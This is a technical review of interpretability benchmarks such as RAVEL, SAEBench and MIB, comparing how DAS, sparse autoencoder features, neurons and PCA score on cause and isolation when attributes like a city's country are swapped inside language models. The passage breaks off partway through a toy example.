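Verbs account for most of MDAS's fall under the harmonic mean. Without them, MDAS trails DAS by 2.2 points instead of 7.7. This gap is small for single runs, so the harmonic mean gives no clear winner on the other four types. The feature-by-feature version is just as close without verbs, with MDBM at 51.4%, DAS at 49.6% and MDAS at 49.0%.

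MDAS has its clearest advantage on cities, where it leads by eight points on the harmonic mean and DAS overtakes it only when cause has more than 0.71 of the weight. For verbs and physical objects, DAS is already slightly ahead at equal weights. Someone who tested only cities would conclude that how the scores are combined hardly matters.

### What are equal weights good for?

Equal weights are a sensible default for a general benchmark. A feature that represents one attribute has to pass both the cause and isolation tests, and without a particular use in mind, there is no obvious reason to weight one more heavily. The plain average also lets readers trace a method's total score back to individual attributes.

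The Disentangle score is also unusually repeatable, because the errors on the cause and isolation scores nearly cancelled in Chanin's reruns. If cause had 70% of the weight, the same errors would raise the standard deviation from 0.1 points to about 0.8. Chanin also compared 34 measures on four similar autoencoder variants. Only seven, including the Disentangle score but not the cause score, separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance.

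But repeatability is no reason to think the weights are right. Karvonen and colleagues don't merge SAEBench's metrics into one number because that would require "arbitrary weighting choices" that could hide trade-offs. The same objection applies to their RAVEL score, which averages cause and isolation. *MIB* reports a single accuracy over both kinds of test, so the proportion of each kind determines its weight.

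Giving more weight to cause suits someone who wants to steer a model, which means changing its output by changing its internal state. If the aim is to make the model place Paris in Asia, it may not matter much that its answer about the timezone also changes. But side effects still matter to some extent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports the intended effect separately from damage to language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. The paper also gives an overall score, the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

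More weight on isolation suits a researcher who wants to claim that a subspace represents a single concept, such as a city's country and not its language. A swap that changes both answers contradicts that claim, however reliably it changes the country. Cause still needs at least about 0.2 of the weight, because below that, leaving the model unchanged would get the highest combined score.

A limit on side effects is often easier to justify than a weight. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses such a limit. For each direction, the researchers steered at six strengths, measured the side effect on neutral sentences, and estimated the intended effect at one fixed level of side effect. When they repeated the comparison at levels from a quarter of that level to four times it, the best directions stayed in the same part of the tested range.

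In RAVEL, the equivalent would be to require a minimum isolation score and then choose the method with the highest cause score. On unfamiliar entities, a minimum between 26% and 65% would select DAS, and one above 65% and up to 87.8% would select MDAS. These cutoffs are rough because the published tables give each method's scores at only one setting.

### When does the weighting not matter?

A method that beats another on both scores also beats it on any weighted average of the two and on their harmonic mean. On unfamiliar entities, every method except PCA, DAS and MDAS is beaten on both scores by some other method, so only those three can win. On familiar entities, PCA is also beaten on both scores, which leaves only DAS and MDAS.

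A method can also lose under every weighting even if no single rival beats it on both scores. On unfamiliar cities, MDBM scores 59.9% on cause and 63.8% on isolation, and no other method beats it on both. But using DAS for half of the swaps and MDAS for the other half would average 65% on cause and 71% on isolation, so either DAS or MDAS beats MDBM at any weighting.

A lead on both scores settles which method ranks higher only if it is larger than the noise on each. DAS leads MDBM by one point on cause, so another run could easily reverse that lead. Sun and colleagues' finding that HyperDAS beats MDAS is more convincing, because its lead on both averages exceeds the rough noise thresholds from Chanin's reruns.

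## Do sparse autoencoder features beat neurons on either score?

In RAVEL's results, the sparse autoencoder beat both neuron masks on isolation, with 67.9% against about 61%, but lost to both on cause by at least 14 points. Part of the difference may come from how the autoencoder features and neurons were selected. Chaudhary and Geiger selected both the same way, by training the same kind of mask on each. None of their four autoencoders clearly beat neurons on either score, although the neurons seem to have separated the attributes very little.

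### Four autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger swapped values at the city's token and studied only two attributes, country and continent. OpenAI's autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the most active entries for each hidden state. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design, and the two from Apollo add training losses to preserve the language model's later computations.

For each set of coordinates, they trained one mask for the country and another for the continent. They made 1,600 swaps for each target and held out a fifth for the test. They used the same 40 cities in training and test to give the autoencoders the best chance. DAS served as the upper reference. The table gives cause before the slash and isolation after it, in percent.

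| Coordinates | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 | 98 / 91 | 93 / 99 |
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 | 97 / 49 | 46 / 98 |
| OpenAI | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 | 88 / 53 | 48 / 91 |
| Bloom | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 | 79 / 48 | 45 / 79 |
| Apollo, output loss | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 | 66 / 22 | 18 / 61 |
| Apollo, output and later layers | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 | 66 / 22 | 18 / 61 |

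OpenAI's autoencoder leads the neurons by four or five points on isolation for the country and by one or two on cause for the continent. Those leads are too small to mean much, because a rate near 50% has a standard error of almost three points with 320 independent test swaps. These swaps reuse 40 cities, so they aren't independent and the real error is probably larger. At layer 5, the same autoencoder falls nine points behind the neurons on cause for the country and seven behind on isolation for the continent. The other three autoencoders never beat the neurons on either score.

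### Did the neurons separate anything?

In the neuron row, answers about the country are right 96% to 98% of the time and answers about the continent 46% to 49% of the time, whichever attribute the mask targets. It is not obvious why a mask that only partly separated the two attributes would give nearly the same accuracies for both targets.

Pairs of cities on the same continent would explain it. Forty cities form exactly 1,600 ordered pairs if each city is also paired with itself, so the data almost certainly includes every pair that shares a continent. On those pairs, the right answer about the continent is the same whatever the mask does. If they make up a share $q$ of the test, a country mask that copies the whole city gets the country right nearly always and the continent right with frequency $q$. A continent mask that copies nothing gets the same two figures. With $q$ at about 47%,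 these two masks reproduce the figures in the neuron row.

That value of $q$ is plausible. If 60% of the cities were on one continent, 30% on a second and 10% on a third, $q$ would be 46%. The mask sizes are also consistent with it, because the country mask swapped most of the neurons and the continent mask only a few. Correcting the continent feature's cause score for the free pairs would lower it from 48% to about 2% for neurons and from 94% to about 89% for DAS.

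So the neuron baseline may do little more than swap all the neurons for one attribute and none for the other. OpenAI's autoencoder shows nearly the same pattern, so both methods fail about equally. The gap to DAS is more informative, because it shows that GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for a city's country and continent, which neither masking neurons nor masking autoencoder features recovered.

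The autoencoder masks were not small either, and they did not narrow "country" down to a handful of entries. Few entries are active on any one city, but at both layers the country masks swapped roughly two thirds of the active ones and the continent masks roughly one third.

### How much of the shortfall is reconstruction error?

Chaudhary and Geiger left the reconstruction error out of the swapped state, so every answer also reflects whatever the autoencoder lost. For two of the four, this loss accounts for most of the gap to the neurons. At layer 5, OpenAI's reconstruction alone left 88% and 90% of answers correct on the two sets of prompts, and its country answers after swapping were right 88% and 91% of the time. Bloom's autoencoder shows a looser match, within about seven points at both layers. (The match fails for Apollo's autoencoders at layer 1.)

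Reconstruction error can't explain the gap between the neurons and DAS, because neurons have no reconstruction error. Even when reconstruction does little damage, as with OpenAI's autoencoder at layer 1, the autoencoder only matches the neurons. Better reconstruction would probably have raised the weaker autoencoders to the neurons' level but not above it.

In some other SAEBench tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the original reconstruction error back after the intervention. When they tried this in their RAVEL test, the cause score fell and the Disentangle score often dropped by about two points, so they leave the error out. The drops would make sense if the error still contains information about the base city. If so, the dictionary misses part of what the model represents about the city's country. That counts against using the dictionary's features as units for causal analysis, although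 the problem is still incomplete reconstruction.

### What does SAEBench's version measure?

Karvonen and colleagues applied Chaudhary and Geiger's mask to more than 200 autoencoders, mainly for Gemma-2-2B. They used three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). After keeping the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate, they trained the mask on 7,000 swaps, half for cause and half for isolation, and tested it on 3,000 others.

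The upper reference learns a rotation and a mask together and scores 0.87. Chanin reran an autoencoder from Google's public Gemma Scope collection several times, and it averaged 0.706. If leaving the model alone scores about 0.5, the autoencoder's score is a little over halfway between that baseline and the upper reference. Some of the remaining gap may come from training time, since the reference trained for ten passes over the data and the autoencoder masks trained for two.

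SAEBench doesn't show whether sparse autoencoder features beat neurons, because its RAVEL test has no neuron mask. Its charts do include principal components as a baseline, with each component treated as a dictionary entry.

The score does vary between autoencoders:

- **Architecture.** Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries so that the smallest one must reconstruct the state on its own, did best, especially with 40 to 200 active entries. Every other design also beat the standard ReLU autoencoder.
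- **Sparsity.** Scores rose as more entries were active, and the test favored more than 400, well above the 20 to 200 that researchers usually choose.
- **Dictionary size.** Karvonen and colleagues report that tests of disentanglement and concept detection mostly got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, except for Matryoshka. The examples they discuss come from other tests, so the evidence for RAVEL itself is thinner.

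The SAEBench paper plots only the average of the two scores, but later papers show that the software also outputs each one separately. Chanin gives a cause score of 0.676, which, given the average of 0.706, implies an isolation score of 0.736. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also reports both scores. Isolation exceeds cause by four to six points in these two cases, compared with 39 points for the autoencoder in RAVEL. A mask trained equally on both objectives evidently produces more even scores than a classifier does.

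Some papers that report a RAVEL score don't use this mask. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a version that picks the entries with probes, so RAVEL scores in two autoencoder papers can come from different selection procedures.

### Splitting and absorption

Two known faults of sparse autoencoders could lower the scores in different ways. In feature splitting, several narrow entries share one general concept. For example, "Asia" might be spread over entries such as East Asian cities and Indian cities. In feature absorption, a specific entry replaces a general one on some inputs. An "Asia" entry might not activate on Tokyo because a "Japan" entry already includes the fact that Japan is in Asia.

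A good mask can compensate for splitting by selecting all the fragments, but not for absorption. If one entry carries both "Japan" and "Asia", the mask can only swap both or neither.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, show why ordinary training encourages this. Suppose that Tokyo's hidden state contains a "Japan" part and an "Asia" part, at right angles and each of length 1. A dictionary with a separate entry for each needs two active entries, with activations that add up to 2. A dictionary with one entry pointing along the sum needs a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the state perfectly. For activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, merging saves

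$$z_1 + z_2 - \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

which is always positive when both are active. A penalty on total activation therefore favors the merged entry, and so does a cap on the number of active entries.

The pressure toward absorption applies whenever one attribute implies another, as country implies continent, so Chaudhary and Geiger's task is especially hard for sparse dictionaries. Absorption would also explain why SAEBench's scores improve with more active entries. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest that strong sparsity packs several concepts into each entry. But an autoencoder with more active entries also reconstructs better and gives the mask more entries to select from, so the trend with sparsity doesn't isolate the effect of absorption.

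Matryoshka autoencoders give better evidence that reconstruction error is not the main limit on the score. They had the best RAVEL scores and the least absorption in SAEBench, even though they reconstructed slightly worse than several other autoencoders.

### What does the average hide in C2R?

C2R is designed to remove splitting and absorption. Its extra loss penalizes pairs of entries that point in similar directions and share activity across a batch of inputs, which pushes the autoencoder to use one entry consistently for one concept. On Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five training seeds, the absorption rate fell from 0.191 to 0.066, and the average similarity between each entry and its closest neighbor fell from 0.33 to 0.10. But Jin and colleagues found that the RAVEL score was comparable to that of the same autoencoder without the extra loss, which suggests that splitting and absorption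 were not what held the score down.

This looks like weak evidence against the absorption explanation, because Jin and colleagues plot only the average of the cause and isolation scores. A cleaner entry might carry more information about the country and raise the cause score, but merging fragments might also bring in information about the language and lower the isolation score. If the two changes cancelled out, the average would stay flat, as it would if neither score had changed.

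The cause and isolation scores do sometimes move in opposite directions. Across the five training seeds in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the standard deviation is 0.018 for the cause score and 0.021 for the isolation score, but only 0.009 for their average, which implies a correlation of about −0.6 between the two scores. Retraining the same design shifts the balance between the scores more than it changes their average, and a new training loss could do the same.

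The absorption measure tests a different problem, whether entries for a word's first letter fail on particular words, so an autoencoder could score better on it and still merge countries with continents. Splitting was also rare to begin with, so the number of entries per first-letter concept fell only from 1.10 to 1.04, where 1 means no splitting.

C2R did improve two other SAEBench tests that intervene on the dictionary. One removes a spurious correlation, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and its score rose from 0.035 to 0.105. The other measures whether an intervention can damage one classifier without damaging others, and its score rose from 0.005 to 0.023. Both tests limit how many entries can be deleted, whereas the RAVEL mask can select any number, so a tidier dictionary should matter more in these two tests. However, Chanin found them the least reliable in SAEBench, with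 scores that can fall as an autoencoder trains for longer.

### Are the features poor units, or poorly used?

Poor feature selection probably explains much of the autoencoder's low cause score in RAVEL, since SAEBench selected features with masks trained on swaps and got much higher cause scores on another model. But the attributes in SAEBench are easier, and no published comparison applies both selection methods to the same autoencoder and reports both cause and isolation scores.

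Better selection also makes the dictionary matter less. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of partly randomized autoencoders, which matched ordinary ones on the RAVEL score. One kind fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the rest, another fixes the encoder, and the third trains the decoder's directions but keeps them within about 37° of their random start. With more than 70,000 entries available, a mask trained on thousands of swaps can apparently build a usable feature from directions that training barely shaped.

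That result is the best evidence that autoencoders don't supply good units for causal analysis. Both kinds of dictionary were tested in the same framework, so selection can't explain it. If the learned directions matched the model's own variables, they should beat nearly random ones. But the comparison averages the cause and isolation scores, so the two kinds of dictionary could still differ on each score. The third control also allows some learning.

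Korznikov and colleagues kept part of each control dictionary random and trained the rest around it, so the controls could still reconstruct hidden states fairly well, explaining 79% of the variance against 85% for ordinary dictionaries. Once a dictionary reconstructs this well, meaningful entries seem to add little to its RAVEL score.

DAS is an imperfect upper reference here because it learns dense directions for the task at hand. It shows that the attributes can be separated, but not that any sparse dictionary could separate them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* provides a closer reference by comparing autoencoders with sparse dictionaries built from task labels. It uses a different GPT-2 small task, identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people. A similar dictionary for cities would show whether the limit comes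 from sparsity or from training without labels.

On present evidence, weak selection and reconstruction error explain why some autoencoders score below neurons, but not why good ones score so far below DAS. The most promising explanation for that gap is absorption, which is a flaw in the features themselves. *MIB* also applies the same kind of mask to neurons and autoencoder features, on newer models, but it reports a single accuracy for cause and isolation together.

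### The 2026 case for neurons

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that the field had abandoned neurons too early. They meant the hidden units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside each layer of a language model, whereas RAVEL's neurons are single dimensions of the hidden state. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation, and that vector usually involves many dimensions. An MLP neuron could therefore correspond to a single attribute even if every dimension of the hidden state mixes several.

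In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons, and that they can study a network directly without training a second model, such as an autoencoder, to untangle it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents MLP neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

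In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neither operation swaps an attribute, so the results don't provide a cause or an isolation score.

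A city's country, language and continent are related, so that study would count a neuron that contributes something generally Japanese as clean. Swapping it could still change the country and the language together. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes it possible to read facts from neurons, but it may make it hard to change one attribute without changing others.

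*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that MLP neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. Steering resembles the cause test more than the isolation test, since its main aim is to change the output.

One objection is that the case may not hold as well in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay close to their normal predictions. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number needed still rose. A mask over MLP neurons would therefore have to be chosen from more active candidates in a larger model. The swaps that RAVEL uses could test whether such a mask still isolates one attribute.

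## What happens when a benchmark gives one accuracy for both demands?

Readers can see RAVEL's reversals only because Huang and colleagues published the cause and isolation scores separately. *MIB*, which runs similar tests on newer models, gives a single accuracy. It counts a swap as a success if the answer changed when it should have, or stayed the same when it should have. A method that rarely changes the answer can therefore get the same accuracy as one that nearly always changes it, and readers can't tell which is which.

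### A balanced test on three attributes

MIB's causal variable track has five tasks. One of them, RAVEL, covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language), each a separate variable in the causal model.

To test a feature, researchers make the same swap in the causal model and in the language model. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two models' outputs match. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. For each feature, half of MIB's base prompts ask about the feature's own attribute, so the answer should change to the source city's value. The other half ask about one of the other two attributes, so the answer should stay the same.

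With equal halves, the accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

where $C$ is the success rate on prompts whose answer should change and $I$ is the success rate on the rest. This is the Disentangle score again, except that $I$ covers two other attributes of a city instead of five. As with that score, an intervention that changes nothing gets about 50%, or a little more if some pairs of cities have the same value.

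The baseline is lower than 50% on one of MIB's arithmetic tasks, where methods look for a variable that records whether the ones digits of a sum carry into the tens. Half of the tests use random sums as sources, which should change the answer about half the time, and the other half use sources that should always change it, so doing nothing would score about 25%. Gemma-2's accuracies on this task, from 30% to 33%, are much lower than its RAVEL results, but they are about as far above their baseline as some of the RAVEL results are above theirs.

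A merged accuracy still sets a lower bound on each of its two parts. Neither $C$ nor $I$ can exceed 100%, so each must be at least $2A - 100\%$. If the accuracy is 85%, both are at least 70%. An accuracy of 60% only guarantees that both are at least 20%, so the two scores could be 20% and 100%, in either order, or 60% each.

### DAS leads, and most other methods stay near the baseline

The table gives the RAVEL baselines for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which has later values than those in MIB's first version. Each entry is the mean accuracy over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

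| Method | Gemma continent | Gemma country | Gemma language | Llama continent | Llama country | Llama language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| SAE | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| PCA | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
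| Full replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest score in every column, and its mean is four to nine points above the mean for neurons. For the continent, its scores at the best layers imply a success rate of at least 66% on each demand, so the features must change the continent fairly often while usually leaving the country and language alone. For the country, this lower bound is much lower, at 34% on Gemma-2 and 28% on Llama-3.1. The SAE's best country feature on Gemma-2 could have a success rate as low as 12% on either demand.

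Full replacement shows that 50% is too low a baseline for the best-layer figures. Copying the whole city should change the target attribute but also the other two, for a score of about 50%, yet full replacement scores 62% for the continent at its best layer on both models. A likely reason is that some pairs of cities share attribute values. If about a quarter of the pairs share a continent and MIB keeps those pairs in the test, an intervention that changes nothing would score about 62%, and the best layer may be one where the swap has no effect. A shared continent alone wouldn't raise the score of a swap that copies everything, because that swap already gets the continent right and gets the other questions right only when the two cities share a country or a language. Timing could also contribute, because a swap partway through the network may come too late to change one attribute but early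 enough to change another.

Masks over the SAE's dictionary entries and over principal components improve very little on full replacement, except for the continent attribute. On country and language, the SAE's best layer scores between one point below full replacement and four points above it, and PCA's best layer scores between four points below and one point above. Neurons do somewhat better, at two to eight points above.

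The small gaps between these methods are also unstable. For Gemma-2's continent variable, MIB's April 2025 preprint reported 75 (84) for DAS, 63 (65) for both neurons and PCA, 64 (70) for the SAE and 48 (64) for full replacement. PCA matched or beat the SAE in five of the six columns in the preprint, but the SAE is ahead in all six in the later figures. Some layer averages changed by as much as seven points between versions, more than the gap between neurons and the SAE in any column.

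Both sets of figures support MIB's conclusion that SAE features are no better than neurons. They give much weaker support to the claim that SAE features are worse. Neurons have the higher mean in every column of the later table, but the SAE's best layer is a point ahead in two of them.

### One mask for three kinds of coordinates

RAVEL used a classifier to select principal components and dictionary entries, but selected neurons with a mask trained on swaps. MIB selects all three with the same kind of trained mask, so it compares them more fairly.

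By the combined score, the order from RAVEL survives: DAS, then neurons, the SAE and PCA. But the gaps at the bottom shrink. On unfamiliar entities in RAVEL, PCA's Disentangle score was nine points below the SAE's and 14 below that of neurons chosen by multi-task masking. In the later MIB figures, averaged over the three attributes, PCA is two points behind the SAE and four or five behind neurons. Most of PCA's deficit in RAVEL therefore probably came from how the classifier selected components, not from the components themselves. (The models, attributes and layers also differ between the two benchmarks, so the comparison is loose.)

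The mask would help PCA most because a mask trained on both demands can always score about 50% by selecting almost nothing. The training of RAVEL's classifier gave no incentive to select so little, and PCA scored well below the score for leaving the model unchanged.

PCA had the highest cause score in RAVEL and the lowest isolation score. How the mask affected this reversal is unknown. With a different selection procedure, PCA could have had a low cause score and a high isolation score, or middling scores on both, and a layer average of 53% would not distinguish these cases.

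### Splitting the results by source prompt

MIB's appendix breaks down some results by the kind of source prompt, but not by whether the answer should have changed. The breakdown covers DAS and full replacement on Gemma-2's country variable.

When the source prompt asks about an attribute, DAS reaches high accuracy at layers 18 and 19, while full replacement does badly at the last prompt token in the later layers. By then, that token's hidden state mostly encodes the model's answer. Suppose the base prompt asks for the country of Paris and the source prompt asks for the language spoken in Tokyo. Copying the whole state would produce "Japanese", which is wrong whether the test calls for Japan or for France. This helps explain how full replacement can average less than 50%.

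DAS is generally less accurate when the sources are Wikipedia sentences. These sentences don't prompt the model for any attribute, so there is no answer at the last token to copy. The useful signal appears in the middle layers, at the last token of the city's name. RAVEL's own tests were all at that token, so this half of MIB resembles them more closely than the other half does.

Country has the lowest layer average for DAS and for all three kinds of mask, on both models. The split by source prompt can't show whether the feature fails to change the country or changes the continent and language too. A feature could always change the country correctly, always change the continent with it and never change the language. If the prompts that should stay the same are divided equally between continent and language, this feature would score 75%, or about 81% if a quarter of the pairs share a continent.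 DAS's best accuracies, 67% and 64%, are below both figures, so even these scores could come from a feature that never separates country from continent.

### Gains from non-linear training

MIB has a public leaderboard that scores submissions on a private test set. The 2025 shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited teams to submit to the leaderboard. One team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. It submitted RAVEL results only for Llama-3.1. It also entered some of the multiple-choice and arithmetic tasks, but not the science questions or indirect-object identification.

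Both extensions add a non-linear step while DAS learns its features. One sends the features through a small neural network that expands them, applies a smooth non-linear function, shrinks them and squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler one, called orthogonal, applies only that last step. On Llama-3.1, the two perform almost identically.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
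|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Non-linear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

These are large gains, especially for the country, where the best layer improves by 14 or 15 points. The guaranteed minimum on each demand rises from 28% to at least 56%. But 79% lies between 75% and 81%, so that accuracy still doesn't show whether the feature separates the country from the continent. On the arithmetic task, the orthogonal version did no better than DAS.

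Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear featurizer can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have, and they ask for further controls. The warning may apply less strongly here because they say the method uses the small network only in training. If the test uses just the learned rotation, then the final feature is an ordinary linear subspace, and the gain shows that standard DAS training had missed a better subspace. They also credit low-dimensional projections for the improvement, so the size of the subspace may matter as much as the non-linearity.

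### Regions instead of directions

The methods so far use the same set of directions to describe every hidden state. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space of hidden states into regions, each with a center and a few directions of its own. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) learns the regions from unlabeled hidden states. It then describes a new hidden state by how strongly the state belongs to each region and how far it lies from that region's center along the region's directions.

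For MIB, Shafran and colleagues selected among the centers and directions with the same kind of mask that MIB uses for neurons, components and dictionary entries. MFA beat both PCA and the SAE on all three attributes and both models, by about 4 to 16 points. It also beat neurons in five of the six cases, but scored 60.0% against their 65.0% for the country on Gemma-2. For the continent, it scored slightly higher than DAS, with 85.7% against 84.2% on Gemma-2 and 81.6% against 81.1% on Llama-3.1. The leads over DAS mean little, because they measured MFA on the validation data and took the other methods' scores from MIB.

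In most cases, the lead over PCA and the SAE is too large for that difference to explain. The type of mask can't explain it either, so MFA's regions seem to be better units for these attributes than principal components or dictionary entries are. When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the centers on Gemma-2, accuracy hardly changed, at 86% for the continent, 64% for the language and 59% for the country. Nearly all of the usable information is therefore in which region a city falls in. That makes sense for continents if the model groups, say, European cities together. But a swap then moves the city towards another group, and may also change everything else that the group's members share. The merged accuracy for Gemma-2's continent limits this side effect, because it is high enough that accuracy on each demand must be at least 71%. For the country, that minimum is only 20%.

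### Both demands in one training target

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI) changes where the training answers come from. DAS needs a set of prompt pairs, each labeled with the answer that the model should give after the swap. PSI needs a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce, and it reads the rest from the model. Let $q(x)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers on prompt $x$, rescaled to add up to one. For a base prompt $b$ and a source $s$, the target on RAVEL is

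$$\tau = \gamma(b)\,q(s) + \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)\,q(b)$$

where $\gamma(b)$ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The cause demand and the isolation demand are thus the two settings of one switch. (For a source such as a Wikipedia sentence, which asks nothing, PSI can get $q(s)$ from a separate question about the attribute.)

When the switch is 0, the target is the model's answer without the swap, so PSI trains the feature to preserve the model's answers even when they are wrong. The isolation score instead compares the output with the correct value. If the model already gets a city's location wrong, the feature's score drops even when the swap didn't change the answer.

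PSI performs about as well as supervised alignment on MIB when both have the same amount of data and training. It uses a linear subspace and doesn't need curated pairs, which usefully reduces the labeling needed. But equal accuracy on a balanced test doesn't imply that the two methods find equivalent features. A method that succeeds 90% of the time on one demand and 50% on the other scores 70%, and so does a method with those rates reversed. A new source of training answers could easily change how a method's successes are split between the two demands.

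### When a method that finds nothing scores well

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) objects to any use of mixed tests and criticizes MIB, among other work. A method that has learned nothing and leaves every answer unchanged passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. If a share $p$ of the pairs should change the answer, this method scores $1 - p$, which is 80% when $p$ is one in five.

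They came across a method of this kind in their own experiments. PLOT looks for variables by recording how swapping each candidate part of a network shifts the output. It does the same for each variable of the causal model, and matches the two collections with optimal transport, a technique for pairing collections at the lowest total cost. On MIB's multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues used a standard version of this matching to choose a layer of Gemma-2 for the position of the correct option. It picked layer 6 in all five runs. Swapping the entire hidden state of the last token there produced the intended answer in 0% of the pairs that should have changed. So early in the network, the swap probably had no effect at all, in which case a half-and-half test would have credited it with about 50%. (A version of the matching that can leave irrelevant layers unmatched chose layer 17 or 19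 instead, with 69% to 78%.)

The objection is weaker against MIB's RAVEL task than against an unbalanced test, since MIB fixes $p$ at one half and the score for doing nothing is at least roughly known. But many of MIB's results are close to that score. An accuracy of 55% could come from a feature that does almost nothing, one that copies almost the whole city, or one that partly works.

Chang and colleagues propose testing each variable on two separate sets of pairs. The source and base have different values for the variable in the sensitivity set and the same value in the invariance set. Sensitivity corresponds closely to the cause score, but it excludes pairs with equal values, which could inflate the score. Invariance corresponds more loosely to isolation, because both require the answer to stay the same but for different reasons. In an invariance test, transferring the continent from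 Rome to Paris should leave the answer unchanged because both cities are in Europe. In RAVEL's isolation test, the continent usually does change, and the answer should stay the same because the prompt asks about something else.

So the two definitions don't work for RAVEL exactly as worded. Swapping Tokyo's continent into "People in Paris speak" changes the continent variable, so the definitions would put the pair in the sensitivity set, even though the right answer is still "French". RAVEL's pairs have to be divided by whether the expected answer changes. PLOT's own tasks don't have this problem, because changing one of the tested variables always changes the output.

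Chang and colleagues report both results for only one task. A small network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Its causal model has one variable for the equality of each pair. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Variable | Test | PLOT (%) | DAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair equal | Sensitivity | 99.2 | 99.4 |
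| First pair equal | Invariance | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Second pair equal | Sensitivity | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Second pair equal | Invariance | 99.0 | 100.0 |

PLOT and DAS both score near the maximum on both tests, so this task can't show whether improving one score lowers the other. PLOT's main advantage here is that it takes about four seconds, while DAS takes about three minutes.

On harder tasks, Chang and colleagues again don't report separate figures. For a recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, they average sensitivity and invariance with equal weight. DAS scores 99.1%, PLOT with principal components up to 93.6%, and PLOT with blocks of neurons as low as 76.7%. An average of 76.7% could come from 53% on one test and 100% on the other. On the multiple-choice task, they test only pairs that should change the answer, so a method can't score by doing nothing, but it isn't penalized for changing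 too much either. They didn't test PLOT on RAVEL.

When only the cause demand counts, Chang and colleagues' masks on the multiple-choice task average 85.7% over the two variables for principal components, 75.6% for dictionary entries and 72.5% for neurons. In the later MIB figures for the same task and model, neurons beat principal components on both variables. PCA also did best on RAVEL when only the cause score counted, but that pattern may not explain the reversal, because Chang and colleagues' experiment differs from MIB's in other ways too. Chang and colleagues fitted their masks on 200 pairs, while MIB had only about 100 training examples, which the MIB paper suggests hurt its principal components. MIB also accepts any continuation that contains the right letter after a space, whereas Chang and colleagues require the model's top prediction to be that letter alone.

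## Does a high cause score show that the network uses the feature?

DAS had the highest cause score in RAVEL on familiar entities and the second highest, after PCA, on unfamiliar ones. It learns its subspace from swaps that are meant to produce the source entity's answer. The subspace it finds could be a feature the network already uses, or it could force the answer through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. The cause score would be high in both cases.

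### A swap that works through an unused direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that shows how this can happen. The network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. The third entry carries the input to the output. The first entry also varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second entry would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

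Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table gives the result of swapping along different directions.

| What is swapped | New state | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
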